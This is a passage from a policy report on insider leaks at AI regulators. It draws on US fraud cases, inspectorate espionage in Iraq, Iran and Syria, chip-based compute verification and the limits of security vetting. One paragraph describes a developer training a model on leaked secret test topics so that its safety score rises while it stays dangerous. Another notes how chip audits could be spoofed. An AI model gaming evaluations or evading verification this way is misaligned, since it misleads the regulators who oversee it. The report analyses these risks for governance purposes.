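### Why are a regulator's plans not property?

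Prosecutors gave up on the KPMG convictions because of another case, which began at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). This federal health agency sets the rates the government pays for medical treatment, so its decisions can move the share prices of healthcare companies. Between 2009 and 2014, CMS employee Christopher Worrall told David Blaszczak, a former colleague who had become a consultant to hedge funds, about planned changes to the rates. Blaszczak passed the information to partners at the fund Deerfield, which bet against the shares of companies that stood to lose.

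In 2018 a jury convicted Worrall, Blaszczak and two Deerfield partners, Theodore Huber and Robert Olan, of wire fraud and of converting (in effect, stealing) government property. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2019. It compared CMS to a newspaper, citing a 1987 Supreme Court ruling that the *Wall Street Journal* had a property right in the contents of a forthcoming column.

The Supreme Court then decided *Kelly v. United States* (2020), about New Jersey officials who had closed lanes leading to a bridge to punish a mayor. It held that allocating traffic lanes is an exercise of regulatory power, and that a scheme to change a regulatory decision does not take the government's property. The officials had wasted public employees' time, but that was not the scheme's aim.

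In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit reconsidered the health agency's case and reversed itself by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that if changing a regulator's decision does not take its property, learning the decision early cannot either. It also rejected the comparison with a newspaper, because CMS does not sell its information or anything else. After a leak, CMS can still adopt the planned rule, change it or drop it, and the government loses no money directly. Judge Richard Sullivan dissented and would have upheld the convictions.

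The majority's point about control is weaker than its point about commerce. A newspaper can also change or drop a column after somebody leaks it, so control alone does not distinguish the two cases. The difference is that the newspaper earns its money by selling information.

The court left an exception for information with "inherent value" to the agency. In 1979 it had ruled that the names of informants were a thing of value to the Drug Enforcement Administration, because a leak could let suspects escape and endanger the informants.

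A related case involved documents more like those an AI regulator might lose. Aytes, an employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, took documents containing plans for winding up four banks in a financial crisis. A jury convicted her of stealing government property, but the trial judge acquitted her. Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2021 after the Justice Department decided her case was not meaningfully different from Blaszczak's.

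### Which offences remain?

The United States has no statute written specifically against insider trading, as the Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision* (2023) points out, so prosecutors have to fit each leak into a more general offence. Several are still available:

- Securities fraud under the Securities Exchange Act applies when someone trades shares on the information. The victims are other investors, so it does not matter whether the regulator owned anything. When an official tips off somebody else, prosecutors must also show that the official got a personal benefit, though it need not be money.
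- Conspiracy to defraud the United States covers agreements to obstruct a government agency by deceit. It does not require property, but it does require at least two people.
- Commodities law has its own offence of using confidential government information for personal gain, which prosecutors have begun to apply to bets on prediction markets.
- Some laws protect particular kinds of record, such as tax returns.
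- Lying to investigators is a crime whether or not the leak was.

These offences are harder to prove than the list suggests. The jury in the Blaszczak case acquitted all four defendants of securities fraud under the Exchange Act. It convicted three of them of conspiracy, but the appeals court set those convictions aside because the jury might have relied on the theory that the agency's plans were property. Prosecutors could have sought a new trial for conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed in July 2023 to drop the charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Drop Charges Against Three in Government Insider Case* (2023).

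Suppose an American AI agency privately decides to delay a new model, and an official reveals this before the announcement. If the official tips off a trader who sells the developer's shares, securities fraud is the obvious charge. If the official tells the developer and nobody trades, prosecutors would probably have to rely on conspiracy to defraud the United States, a charge the jury rejected in the KPMG trial. An official who tells a newspaper might not have committed a crime, unless the decision was classified or the story included a company's trade secrets. The agency could dismiss the official in every case.

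A developer's documents may have more protection than the regulator's decisions. A company sells products based on its secrets, so prosecutors could argue that an official who leaks its security plan has taken the company's property, even though the regulator held the plan. The Aytes case does not rule this out, because she was charged with stealing from the government. But the argument is untested for material held by an AI agency.

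A recent ruling suggests that the National Security Agency's test methods might fall under the exception for inherent value. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, made more than $400,000 on the prediction market Polymarket by betting on the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. In October 2026 Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges. She held that military plans are property because of their value to the military, and she distinguished them from the health agency's rates, as Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on 7 December.

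### Trading, publishing and spying

| Route | Insider | What they gained | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Cheng Yi Liang, chemist at the Food and Drug Administration | About $3.8 million, including losses avoided | Five years (2012) |
| Press | Charles Littlejohn, contractor at the Internal Revenue Service | No known payment | Five years (2024) |
| Press | Natalie Edwards, senior adviser at the Treasury's financial crime unit | No known payment | Six months (2021) |
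| Alleged foreign recruitment | John Rogers, senior adviser at the Federal Reserve | Academic posts and money, according to prosecutors | 38 months, for a false statement (2026) |

Liang had access to the Food and Drug Administration's internal system for tracking drug applications. Between 2006 and 2011 he traded ahead of at least 27 announcements about 19 companies, buying shares before approvals and betting against them before bad news. He used accounts in other people's names, including his mother's, and left them off his annual financial disclosure forms. Investigators put software on his work computer that captured what he was reading, and saw him look up an antidepressant that was about to win approval while he was buying the manufacturer's shares. Because Liang did the trading himself, prosecutors did not have to show that he had received something in exchange for a tip.

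Littlejohn worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, the contractor that employed Snowden when he went public. He returned to work on tax data in 2017 in order to get Donald Trump's returns, so he is another exception to the pattern of insiders who turn against their employer only after joining. He gave Trump's returns to *The New York Times* and the records of thousands of very wealthy people to the news organisation ProPublica. He kept his database searches broad so that they would not point to Trump, and uploaded the results to a private website to avoid the controls on large downloads. The tax agency later notified more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses, that he might have exposed their information.

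Edwards gave a BuzzFeed News reporter banks' confidential reports to the government about suspicious transactions. About a dozen articles at the time drew on her disclosures. By most accounts, so did the FinCEN Files, a 2020 investigation that used more than 2,100 such reports. She said she was exposing wrongdoing.

Edwards and Littlejohn each pleaded guilty to an offence with a maximum sentence of five years, but Littlejohn's sentence was ten times as long as Edwards's. Neither case depended on whether the records were property, because Congress had made it a crime to disclose tax returns and reports on suspicious transactions. American law has no equivalent for a developer's safety tests, apart from the Trade Secrets Act, which has a maximum sentence of one year.

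Rogers advised the Federal Reserve on international finance until 2021 and had access to confidential material on interest rates. Prosecutors say a Chinese intelligence operative, Hummin Lee, met him at a conference in China in 2017 and later received information from him in hotel rooms, at meetings disguised as academic "classes". According to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced*, Rogers removed classification markings from documents before emailing them to his personal account. Prosecutors alleged that a Chinese university paid him about $450,000 in 2023. China could have profited from advance notice of interest rate decisions because it holds a large amount of American government debt.

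On 3 February 2026 the jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to steal confidential information for Chinese agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). It convicted him of lying to the Federal Reserve's inspector general in 2020 by answering "Never" when asked whether he had shared restricted information outside the Board. The verdict supports the conclusion that he disclosed such information, but it does not establish that he spied. In July Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced him to 38 months, less than the 60 prosecutors had requested.

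### Which route fits an AI regulator?

Of these cases, KPMG's looks most like what an AI regulator should expect. Few people can test frontier models, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he joined the American AI safety institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined Britain's. Nobody has accused either man of leaking anything. But testers at these institutes often have friends at the developers, and a developer can usually pay them much more than a government.

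A job offer is also a useful way to pay for information because it looks innocent. Holder received no cash, and a check of her bank account in May 2015 would have shown nothing unusual. Firms have good reasons to hire former inspectors, who know what a regulator considers a serious mistake. KPMG could lawfully have paid Sweet for that experience, but using the list of inspections was unlawful. A new employee who wants to please may find it hard to tell where experience ends and confidential information begins.

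An AI developer would gain more from knowing what a regulator's tests contain than from a list of inspection targets, because it can guess that the regulator will test its flagship model. For example, a regulator might use secret questions to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A tester who moved to the developer might remember the topics, and the developer could train the model to refuse questions about them. The model's score would improve even if it still answered equally dangerous questions on other topics. The regulator might then mistake the higher score for real progress, as the PCAOB did with KPMG's audits.

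The temptation depends on the consequences of a bad result. KPMG's executives were under pressure from the SEC, which had repeatedly criticised the firm's audits. A developer that fails a voluntary test in Washington or London may suffer only some embarrassment, whereas the European Commission can impose large fines. If governments require models to pass a test before release, the questions will become much more valuable to developers.

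Leaks can also continue after the first official has left. Sweet's files were soon out of date, but KPMG got newer ones because he knew Holder and she knew Wada. Blaszczak likewise relied on a former colleague who still worked at the health agency, although he was paid by hedge funds, which the agency did not regulate. A ban on working for developers would therefore not cover a former official who advises investors. KPMG has since made leaked lists less useful by locking audit files within two business days of issuing a report, instead of allowing 45 days.

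People who move the other way, from a developer to the regulator, might favour their old employer or still own its shares. Some of their former colleagues may also want to hear how a rival's model performed. None of the cases above began this way, so the concern rests on reasoning rather than a documented leak.

Trading is the next most likely route. Prediction markets have made it easier for officials to profit from secrets about private companies. In May 2026 prosecutors in New York accused a Google employee of using company secrets to win over $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Gokmen (2026), in *Trial date set for US soldier in $400K Maduro prediction market case*. A tester who knows that a model has failed could bet against its release this month, even if the developer is not publicly traded. Staff may not think of this as insider trading. Lawyers for Van Dyke, the soldier in the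 Maduro case, plan to argue that such bets were common among soldiers, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*.

Disclosure to the press is likely too, since some testers will care a great deal about what they find. Foreign recruitment is probably the rarest of the four routes and could be the most damaging. It may also begin with a career opportunity. Rogers allegedly received professorships, and an AI tester could be invited to lecture abroad or advise a foreign laboratory. The tester's employer would struggle to tell such an offer from an ordinary one.

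## What happens when an inspectorate employs nationals of rival states?

A national regulator can hire only its own citizens, but an international AI agency would have to send, say, Chinese inspectors into American laboratories and American inspectors into Chinese ones. No such agency exists, but three international inspectorates have had to handle one state's secrets with another state's citizens among their inspectors. UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, searched for banned weapons in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the ban on chemical weapons.

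### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM began with no staff of its own and no regular budget. Governments lent it almost all its people and went on paying them, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its UN successor, UNMOVIC. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that more than 30 governments also gave the inspectors intelligence, although only a handful apparently took part in covert collection.

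The most damaging accusation concerned the cameras UNSCOM used to monitor Iraqi weapons plants and laboratories. Inspectors originally had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Those messages had little to do with banned weapons. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, but told neither of the two diplomats who led the commission in those years, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia. American officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms inspections and decided that it was unlikely to be discovered.

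Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over.

The US government did confirm its part in a different operation, which UNSCOM had requested. Inspectors carried scanners to listen in on the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons, and Time reported that Israel's Mossad supplied the scanners. American agencies gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so the material reportedly helped Washington choose targets for its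 air strikes in December 1998. This operation may be the more useful warning for an AI agency, because nobody had to deceive UNSCOM's leaders, who accepted help from a state that had its own use for the results.

Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before the main press reports of spying appeared between January and March 1999, so those reports did not end the inspections. Iraq had also been hiding weapons programmes for years, which gave it its own reasons to want the inspectors gone. But it had long accused UNSCOM of spying and had barred American inspectors for a time, and the reports made those complaints credible. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and UN inspectors did not return until November 2002.

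Trust had broken down inside UNSCOM too. According to an article republished by the Global Policy Forum, Russia and France added "political advisers" to the permanent staff, and colleagues from other countries thought the advisers' job was to monitor and influence the work. Iraq may also have had sources in the commission. *The source Duelfer didn't quote*, an opinion piece in Dawn, cites an unnamed former Iraqi intelligence officer who said his branch recruited spies among the inspectors, but his claim appears to be uncorroborated.

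Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, set out a UN panel's proposals for restarting the inspections. Staff would be international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. Intelligence would flow "one-way only", from states to the inspectors. The new body, UNMOVIC, put its staff on UN contracts and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. According to MacAskill, in *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'*, it had recruited 270 people from 44 countries by November 2002, only 27 of them American. Governments had still supplied about half of the 270. When Iraq asked for a guarantee that there would be no more spies, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, replied that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated".

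These reforms had drawbacks. Governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best experts free of charge, and those experts were hard to replace because very few people have produced biological weapons in bulk. An AI agency would also struggle to find experts, because most people who have trained a frontier model work for American or Chinese companies. The Institute for Science and International Security objected to the one-way rule because inspectors who find a suspicious machine often need to ask the country that sold it for information. An AI inspector who found an unregistered chip would likewise need to ask its maker about it, which would reveal something about the laboratory that had it.

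### How the IAEA protects what it learns

IAEA staff may not take instructions from governments or disclose confidential information. The agency's standard agreement with states lets it share what it learns only with its governing board and with staff who need it for their work. A state can also insist that inspectors read especially sensitive designs on the state's premises, so the agency never holds a copy that an employee could steal. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for some police systems.

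States also have a say in who inspects them. The agency proposes an inspector by name, and the state can refuse that person or withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to the board. A state can use this veto to keep out someone it suspects of spying, or an inspector who is too good at the job. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, about a third of the core group.

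Under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a state can ask for "managed access" to a sensitive site. The state might cover equipment, switch off screens or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. It may protect commercial secrets and details that would help somebody build a weapon, but it may not stop the agency from checking for undeclared nuclear material. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. An AI laboratory could use managed access to let inspectors count its chips while keeping them away from its researchers' screens.

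### Did the IAEA leak Iran's secrets?

In June 2025 Iran published what it described as captured Israeli documents. According to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, Iranian sources told the Fars news agency that the documents showed "complete coordination between the IAEA and Israel", and that someone had given Israel Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA. The Jerusalem Post described the release as an attempt to discredit the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, when Iran expected to be condemned by the IAEA's board. Israel is a member of the IAEA, so contact between Grossi and its ambassador would not in itself show that he leaked secrets.

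The agency accused Iran of a similar offence. On 9 June Grossi confirmed that the IAEA had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Both charges could be true. If Grossi is right, Iran had an insider at the agency, a source in a member government or access to someone's computers, and the agency has not publicly established which.

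Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it (IAEA, 2025). Leaking was one of Iran's grievances, but the bombing of its nuclear sites would probably have led it to suspend cooperation anyway. In September 2026 Iran was still claiming that breaches of confidentiality at the agency had helped saboteurs (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026), but it had not publicly proved this.

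Iran uses the word "leak" loosely. It has protested at Grossi's own public remarks about where its nuclear material is, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reports that Iran also threatened legal action after Western media obtained an IAEA report. The agency sends such reports to its member states, so the leaker may well have been a diplomat, whom the agency does not employ and cannot dismiss. An AI agency that reported to governments would have the same weakness, however carefully it chose its inspectors.

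### The Douma documents

In March 2019 the OPCW concluded that an attack on the Syrian town of Douma the year before had probably involved a toxic chemical containing chlorine. Syria and its ally Russia denied that Syrian forces had used one. In May a website published an internal OPCW engineering assessment, which suggested that two gas cylinders found in the town had been placed there by hand rather than dropped from an aircraft.

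The OPCW appointed outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), "Inspector A", who wrote the assessment, had played a minor supporting role in the Douma investigation. His team leader told him not to contact outsiders, but he recruited university professors and told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that supposedly held only public material, but forensic analysis found documents on it from the OPCW's most sensitive category. "Inspector B" left in August 2018 but kept discussing equally sensitive material with former colleagues.

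The investigators never found out who gave the assessment to the website. Both men refused to cooperate, and Inspector A had shown the document to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

One of the two inspectors, Ian Henderson, told an informal meeting of Security Council members that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. He said he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard, according to the United Nations (2020) record. The OPCW replied that neither inspector had seen most of the evidence, which the mission gathered or analysed in its last seven months. Independent experts and journalists who reviewed the leaked papers concluded that the papers did not undermine the final report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*.

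The OPCW did not report any sign that a foreign state had recruited either man, so the case is weak evidence about the risk of employing rival nationals. It better illustrates how a state can exploit an inspectorate's internal disputes, since Russia cited the leaks as proof that the investigation was flawed. If an AI agency found that a country had secretly trained a forbidden model, a leaked draft by one inspector who had doubts would give that country a reason to reject the finding.

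The OPCW also had few ways to punish anyone. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them after they leave, but it has no police or courts. Its director-general can waive an official's immunity after a serious breach, but a prosecution would then depend on whether some country's law protected the organisation's secrets. The OPCW responded with more training, an annual staff declaration and a review of its rules.

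### Why can't the agency use national clearances?

A security clearance records one government's judgement that a person is loyal to it. If Gellman's account is right, the technicians who bugged the relay stations would have passed American vetting easily, and they were a danger to UNSCOM because they were loyal to Washington. China would therefore have little reason to be reassured by an American inspector's Top Secret clearance, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese one.

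The agency could not easily do the vetting itself either. To check a Chinese inspector properly, it would need bank records and interviews with neighbours in China, which it could get only with the Chinese government's help. Its vetting files would also be a target for theft.

Allies accept each other's clearances. NATO relies on its members to vet their own officials, which is how Herman Simm, the Russian mole in Estonia's defence ministry, came to be responsible for the alliance's secrets there. Rivals have settled for weaker assurances, such as UN contracts, a wide mix of nationalities and a veto over individual inspectors. These make one country less likely to dominate the staff, but they reveal little about whether a particular inspector is a spy.

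### Could inspectors learn less?

If nobody can vouch for the inspectors, the agency can limit what they see. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show the inspector only a red or green light. The light would show whether the container held weapons plutonium without revealing how the weapon worked. The three never put the equipment into routine use.

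Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a similar check for AI chips. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, which must solve them by a deadline. A chip that misses the deadline may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

If a company declares that 100,000 chips are idle but is secretly training a model on 1,000 of them, an auditor who tests 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one busy chip (1 − 0.99^300). The company could defeat the test by having a spare chip respond in place of a busy one, unless the hardware proved which chip had responded. The test also covers only chips the auditor knows about. In a working data centre, most chips are busy for legitimate reasons, so the auditor would need another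 way to tell forbidden training from ordinary customer use.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines chips that could report more than this, including how much computation a training run used and what data went into it. Outsiders might also be able to evaluate a model without access to its weights. But the designers would have to stop the reports from leaking trade secrets and make them work across many kinds of chip and network. They would also have to make the chips resistant to tampering by states, which is hard when a state can keep the chips in its own building for months. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit to look for tampering. This would bring foreign nationals back into the data centre, but they could examine the hardware without reading any code.

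The chips themselves could also arouse suspicion. Most advanced chips come from companies in the United States and allied countries, so China might fear that a chip meant to report only its workload also secretly passes information to Washington. Iraq agreed to relay stations that were supposed to carry only camera pictures. Both sides would probably have to examine the chip's design before either trusted it.

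Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national regulation. Only countries whose regulators it certified could import advanced chips. Each laboratory's secrets could then stay mostly with its own government, but the agency would depend on regulators who might want to protect their country's leading company.

These narrow checks would not replace safety testing. Counting busy chips cannot show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and Belfield expects testers to need access to the model itself and perhaps its weights. The checks are better suited to a treaty that limits computing power. They also depend on Belfield's assumption that frontier training will keep needing huge, visible data centres. Better algorithms or training spread across many sites could undermine that assumption. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett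 and Scher, 2025), a research agenda, still lists how governments can monitor even the computing power they know about as an open question.

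## How does vetting work, and what does it catch?

An international AI agency would have no reliable way to vet its inspectors, but a national agency can use its government's clearance system. Such systems miss people. Ames, Montes, Snowden and Teixeira all held US clearances while they were betraying secrets. Nobody knows how many others these systems have kept out, because there is no record of would-be spies who never applied.

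### One applicant, from questionnaire to decision

Imagine a 31-year-old engineer who has spent six years at an AI developer in San Francisco. She wants a US government job testing AI models, which requires a Top Secret clearance. She is an American citizen, owes $60,000 and used cannabis, legally under California law, until last year. Her husband's parents live in Shanghai.

A candidate can't apply for a security clearance on her own, so the agency that wants to hire her has to sponsor her. *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* (Collins, 2026) lists the stages that follow as application, investigation, adjudication and continuous vetting.

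The application is Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. The engineer lists every home and job of the past ten years and names people who can confirm them. She also reports foreign travel, drug use and money troubles from about the past seven years, as well as close foreign contacts in that period, including her parents-in-law. Deliberately lying on the form is a federal crime, and it can lead to rejection even when the truth would not have.

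Investigators then compare the applicant's answers with police, court and credit records. Most investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that carries out most federal background checks. They rely mainly on records for a Secret clearance, but for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know her, such as former managers and neighbours.

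An official called an adjudicator makes the decision, using 13 guidelines that have applied across the government since 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. The adjudicator weighs each concern against facts that reduce it and looks at the person as a whole, without using a points system. If any doubt remains, the adjudicator decides against the applicant.

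The engineer's debts will matter little if she is paying them off on schedule. Her cannabis use is recent, so she will probably have to show that she has stopped. Her parents-in-law may be the hardest problem, because Chinese officials could pressure them and she can do nothing about it. If the adjudicator refuses her, she can see the reasons, respond and appeal.

The guidelines concentrate on foreign states and general reliability, and barely cover the risk shown by the KPMG case. Nobody will refuse the engineer because she still has friends at the developer whose models she will test, or because she might like to return there at three times the salary. Brian Sweet, who took the audit regulator's inspection lists to KPMG, could well have passed vetting. Separate ethics rules deal with any shares the engineer owns in her old employer, but they can't stop her from hoping to work there again.

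### Checking people after they are hired

Under the older system, investigators reviewed people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. If an employee went bankrupt a month after a review, nobody would check for years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018, replaces these reviews with continuous vetting, which means automated checks of records throughout a person's employment. The checks cover arrests, credit, foreign travel, suspicious financial transactions, terrorism databases and other public records. A match produces an alert, and a person decides how to respond.

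Continuous vetting fits the evidence better, because most insiders in the research by Jaros and colleagues became threats only after they were hired. It might also have helped catch Ames sooner. Banks had reported three of his large cash transactions to the Treasury, the first in 1985, but the CIA learned of the reports only years later. Continuous vetting would have done little to stop the bulk leakers, though, because a credit file doesn't show resentment of a manager or anger about a policy.

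The reform depends on a computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which the Pentagon originally planned to finish in 2019. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now expects to finish it in 2027 or 2028, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo* reported that the government has spent about $2.4 billion on NBIS and on keeping the old systems running, and expects to need another $2.2 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, still considers the schedule unreliable. In February, ClearanceJobs (2026) listed wider coverage for continuous vetting among the near-term plans.

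It is hard to find out how well the alerts work. In a separate review of seven agencies, GAO judged 86% of their continuous vetting data for one quarter of 2024 to be inaccurate or incomplete, so officials can't say with much confidence how the programme performs. These data were statistics for overseeing the process, not records of individual employees, so the 86% is not the share of alerts that were wrong. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that by September 2026 contractors had complained and the DCSA was gathering more information on how agencies manage and resolve alerts.

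An alert is also useless if managers leave the person in place. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The department replied that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that these employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

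Vetting has become faster, but figures differ on how long it still takes. A GAO official told Congress in February 2026 that a Top Secret clearance takes over 200 days, 80% longer than the government's goal. The government's progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, put the DCSA's backlog at about 117,000 cases at the end of 2025, down 56% since January of that year. The time for Top Secret investigations had fallen by 50 days, or 32%, which implies a drop from about 156 days to 106.

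Both accounts can be right. The progress report leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and counts only the time spent on the investigation, while the GAO official was describing the time it takes to grant a clearance. Official figures are also somewhat suspect, because GAO found that much of what the government reported for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long vetting took.

The DCSA hopes AI will help with vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants software to make "little tiny decisions" and bring them to a human. That should suit clerical work, such as matching an address to a record, but it will not settle how much weight to give a family tie abroad, such as a father-in-law in Shanghai.

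### Britain and the European Union

Britain has several levels of vetting, and these three matter most for an AI agency:

| Level | Main checks | What it allows | UK residence normally expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | Ordinary official material and occasional access to Secret | No fixed period |
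| Security Check | Adds the full criminal record, credit history and MI5's records | Regular access to Secret | Five years |
| Developed Vetting | Adds a long personal interview, a full review of finances and enquiries with referees | Regular access to Top Secret | Ten years |

The baseline check confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, but it is not a security clearance. Confirming identity is useful because North Koreans have used stolen identities to get remote technical jobs at American companies. In past job advertisements, Britain's AI Security Institute required the baseline check, preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and asked for higher clearance only in some roles. If it still does this, many of its testers may never have had a credit check.

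American vetting rules start from citizenship, whereas British rules depend mainly on where someone has lived, because vetting officers need records they can search. A French researcher who has spent six years in London may therefore qualify for a Security Check, while a British citizen who has just returned from eight years at a Californian AI company may have more trouble.

The European Commission cannot investigate its own staff in this way, because it has no police files or intelligence service. When an official needs access to information classified as EU Confidential or above, the Commission asks the security authority of the official's home country to do the vetting, then grants its own authorisation based on the result. Two colleagues in the AI Office could therefore have had quite different checks, one by Estonia and one by Portugal. The arrangement relies on the same trust between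 allies that let Herman Simm look after NATO's secrets. The vetting also applies only to access to classified information, so an official may not need clearance to read a developer's trade secrets.

### The arithmetic of looking for spies

Some American agencies add a polygraph test. They include the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, whose director decides which AI models count as covered frontier models. The machine records physical reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks, for example, whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. The examiner then infers from the charts whether the employee lied.

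The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why polygraphs work badly for screening staff. It uses the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and a test that examiners can make more or less sensitive.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5% |
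| Cautious | 2 | 39 | 8 | 2 ÷ 41 = 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80% of spies and wrongly fails 16% of innocent people. Because innocent people outnumber spies by 999 to 1, the test puts 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it catches. At the cautious setting, that number falls to about 20, but the test misses four in five spies.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The chance that a given employee is a spy is 0.1% before the test and 8 in 9,959, or 0.08%, after a pass at the cautious setting. Ames and Montes both passed while they were spying.

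The table's figures favor the polygraph because they are based on an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if someone picks one liar and one honest person at random, the liar's result will look more deceptive nine times in ten, which is not the same as the test being right 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The council plotted 52 sets of laboratory results against curves at 0.81 and 0.91, so 0.90 is near the top of that range. The council also expected accuracy to be lower in real screening, because a vague question about a whole career is harder to judge than a question about one theft. Spies may also have trained to beat the test.

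Treating a failed polygraph as a reason to look more closely helps only if investigators can then recognise a spy. If they can, the follow-up investigations are worth the money. Assuming each one costs $10,000, 1,606 of them would cost about $16 million, or $2 million for each of the eight spies, which is cheap compared with the damage that Ames did. But the CIA had looked into Ames's spending and accepted his explanation. The council made the same point by noting that doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, while no such second test exists for spies.

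An AI agency would probably be much smaller than the council's example. If it had 300 staff and spies were equally rare, the chance that it employed any spy would be about one in four (1 − 0.999^300 = 26%). The sensitive setting would still fail about 48 innocent people. An agency that depends on a few dozen good testers could not easily put 48 employees under suspicion when it probably had no spy.

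Research since 2003 does not seem to have overturned the council's conclusions. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, both critics of the usual polygraph method, reviewed the newer studies and found that the quality of the research had hardly changed and that the council's conclusions still stood. Charles Honts and two colleagues, who are more favourable to the polygraph, reported fairly high accuracy in a 2021 meta-analysis. Most of that evidence again concerns specific incidents, such as a mock theft, so it is of little use for judging screening. Even a much better test would struggle, because the false alarm rate would have to fall from 16% to 0.08% for spies to make up half of the people who fail, with the test still catching 80% of spies.

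Other warning signs have the same problem as polygraphs. Debts, odd travel and contacts abroad are far more common than espionage, so any one of these signs will mostly point to innocent people.

### What else can vetting achieve?

Vetting can deter people from applying for sensitive jobs. Someone who has already agreed to work for a foreign service may apply for a less sensitive job to avoid having an investigator talk to the neighbours. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably has some value as a deterrent and also leads people to admit things they would otherwise hide. Howard's admissions, for example, led the CIA to dismiss him before he could take up his post in Moscow.

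These benefits depend on what applicants believe about the polygraph, so they would exist even if it didn't work. An agency benefits when its staff think the test is accurate, but managers who share that belief may relax other precautions.

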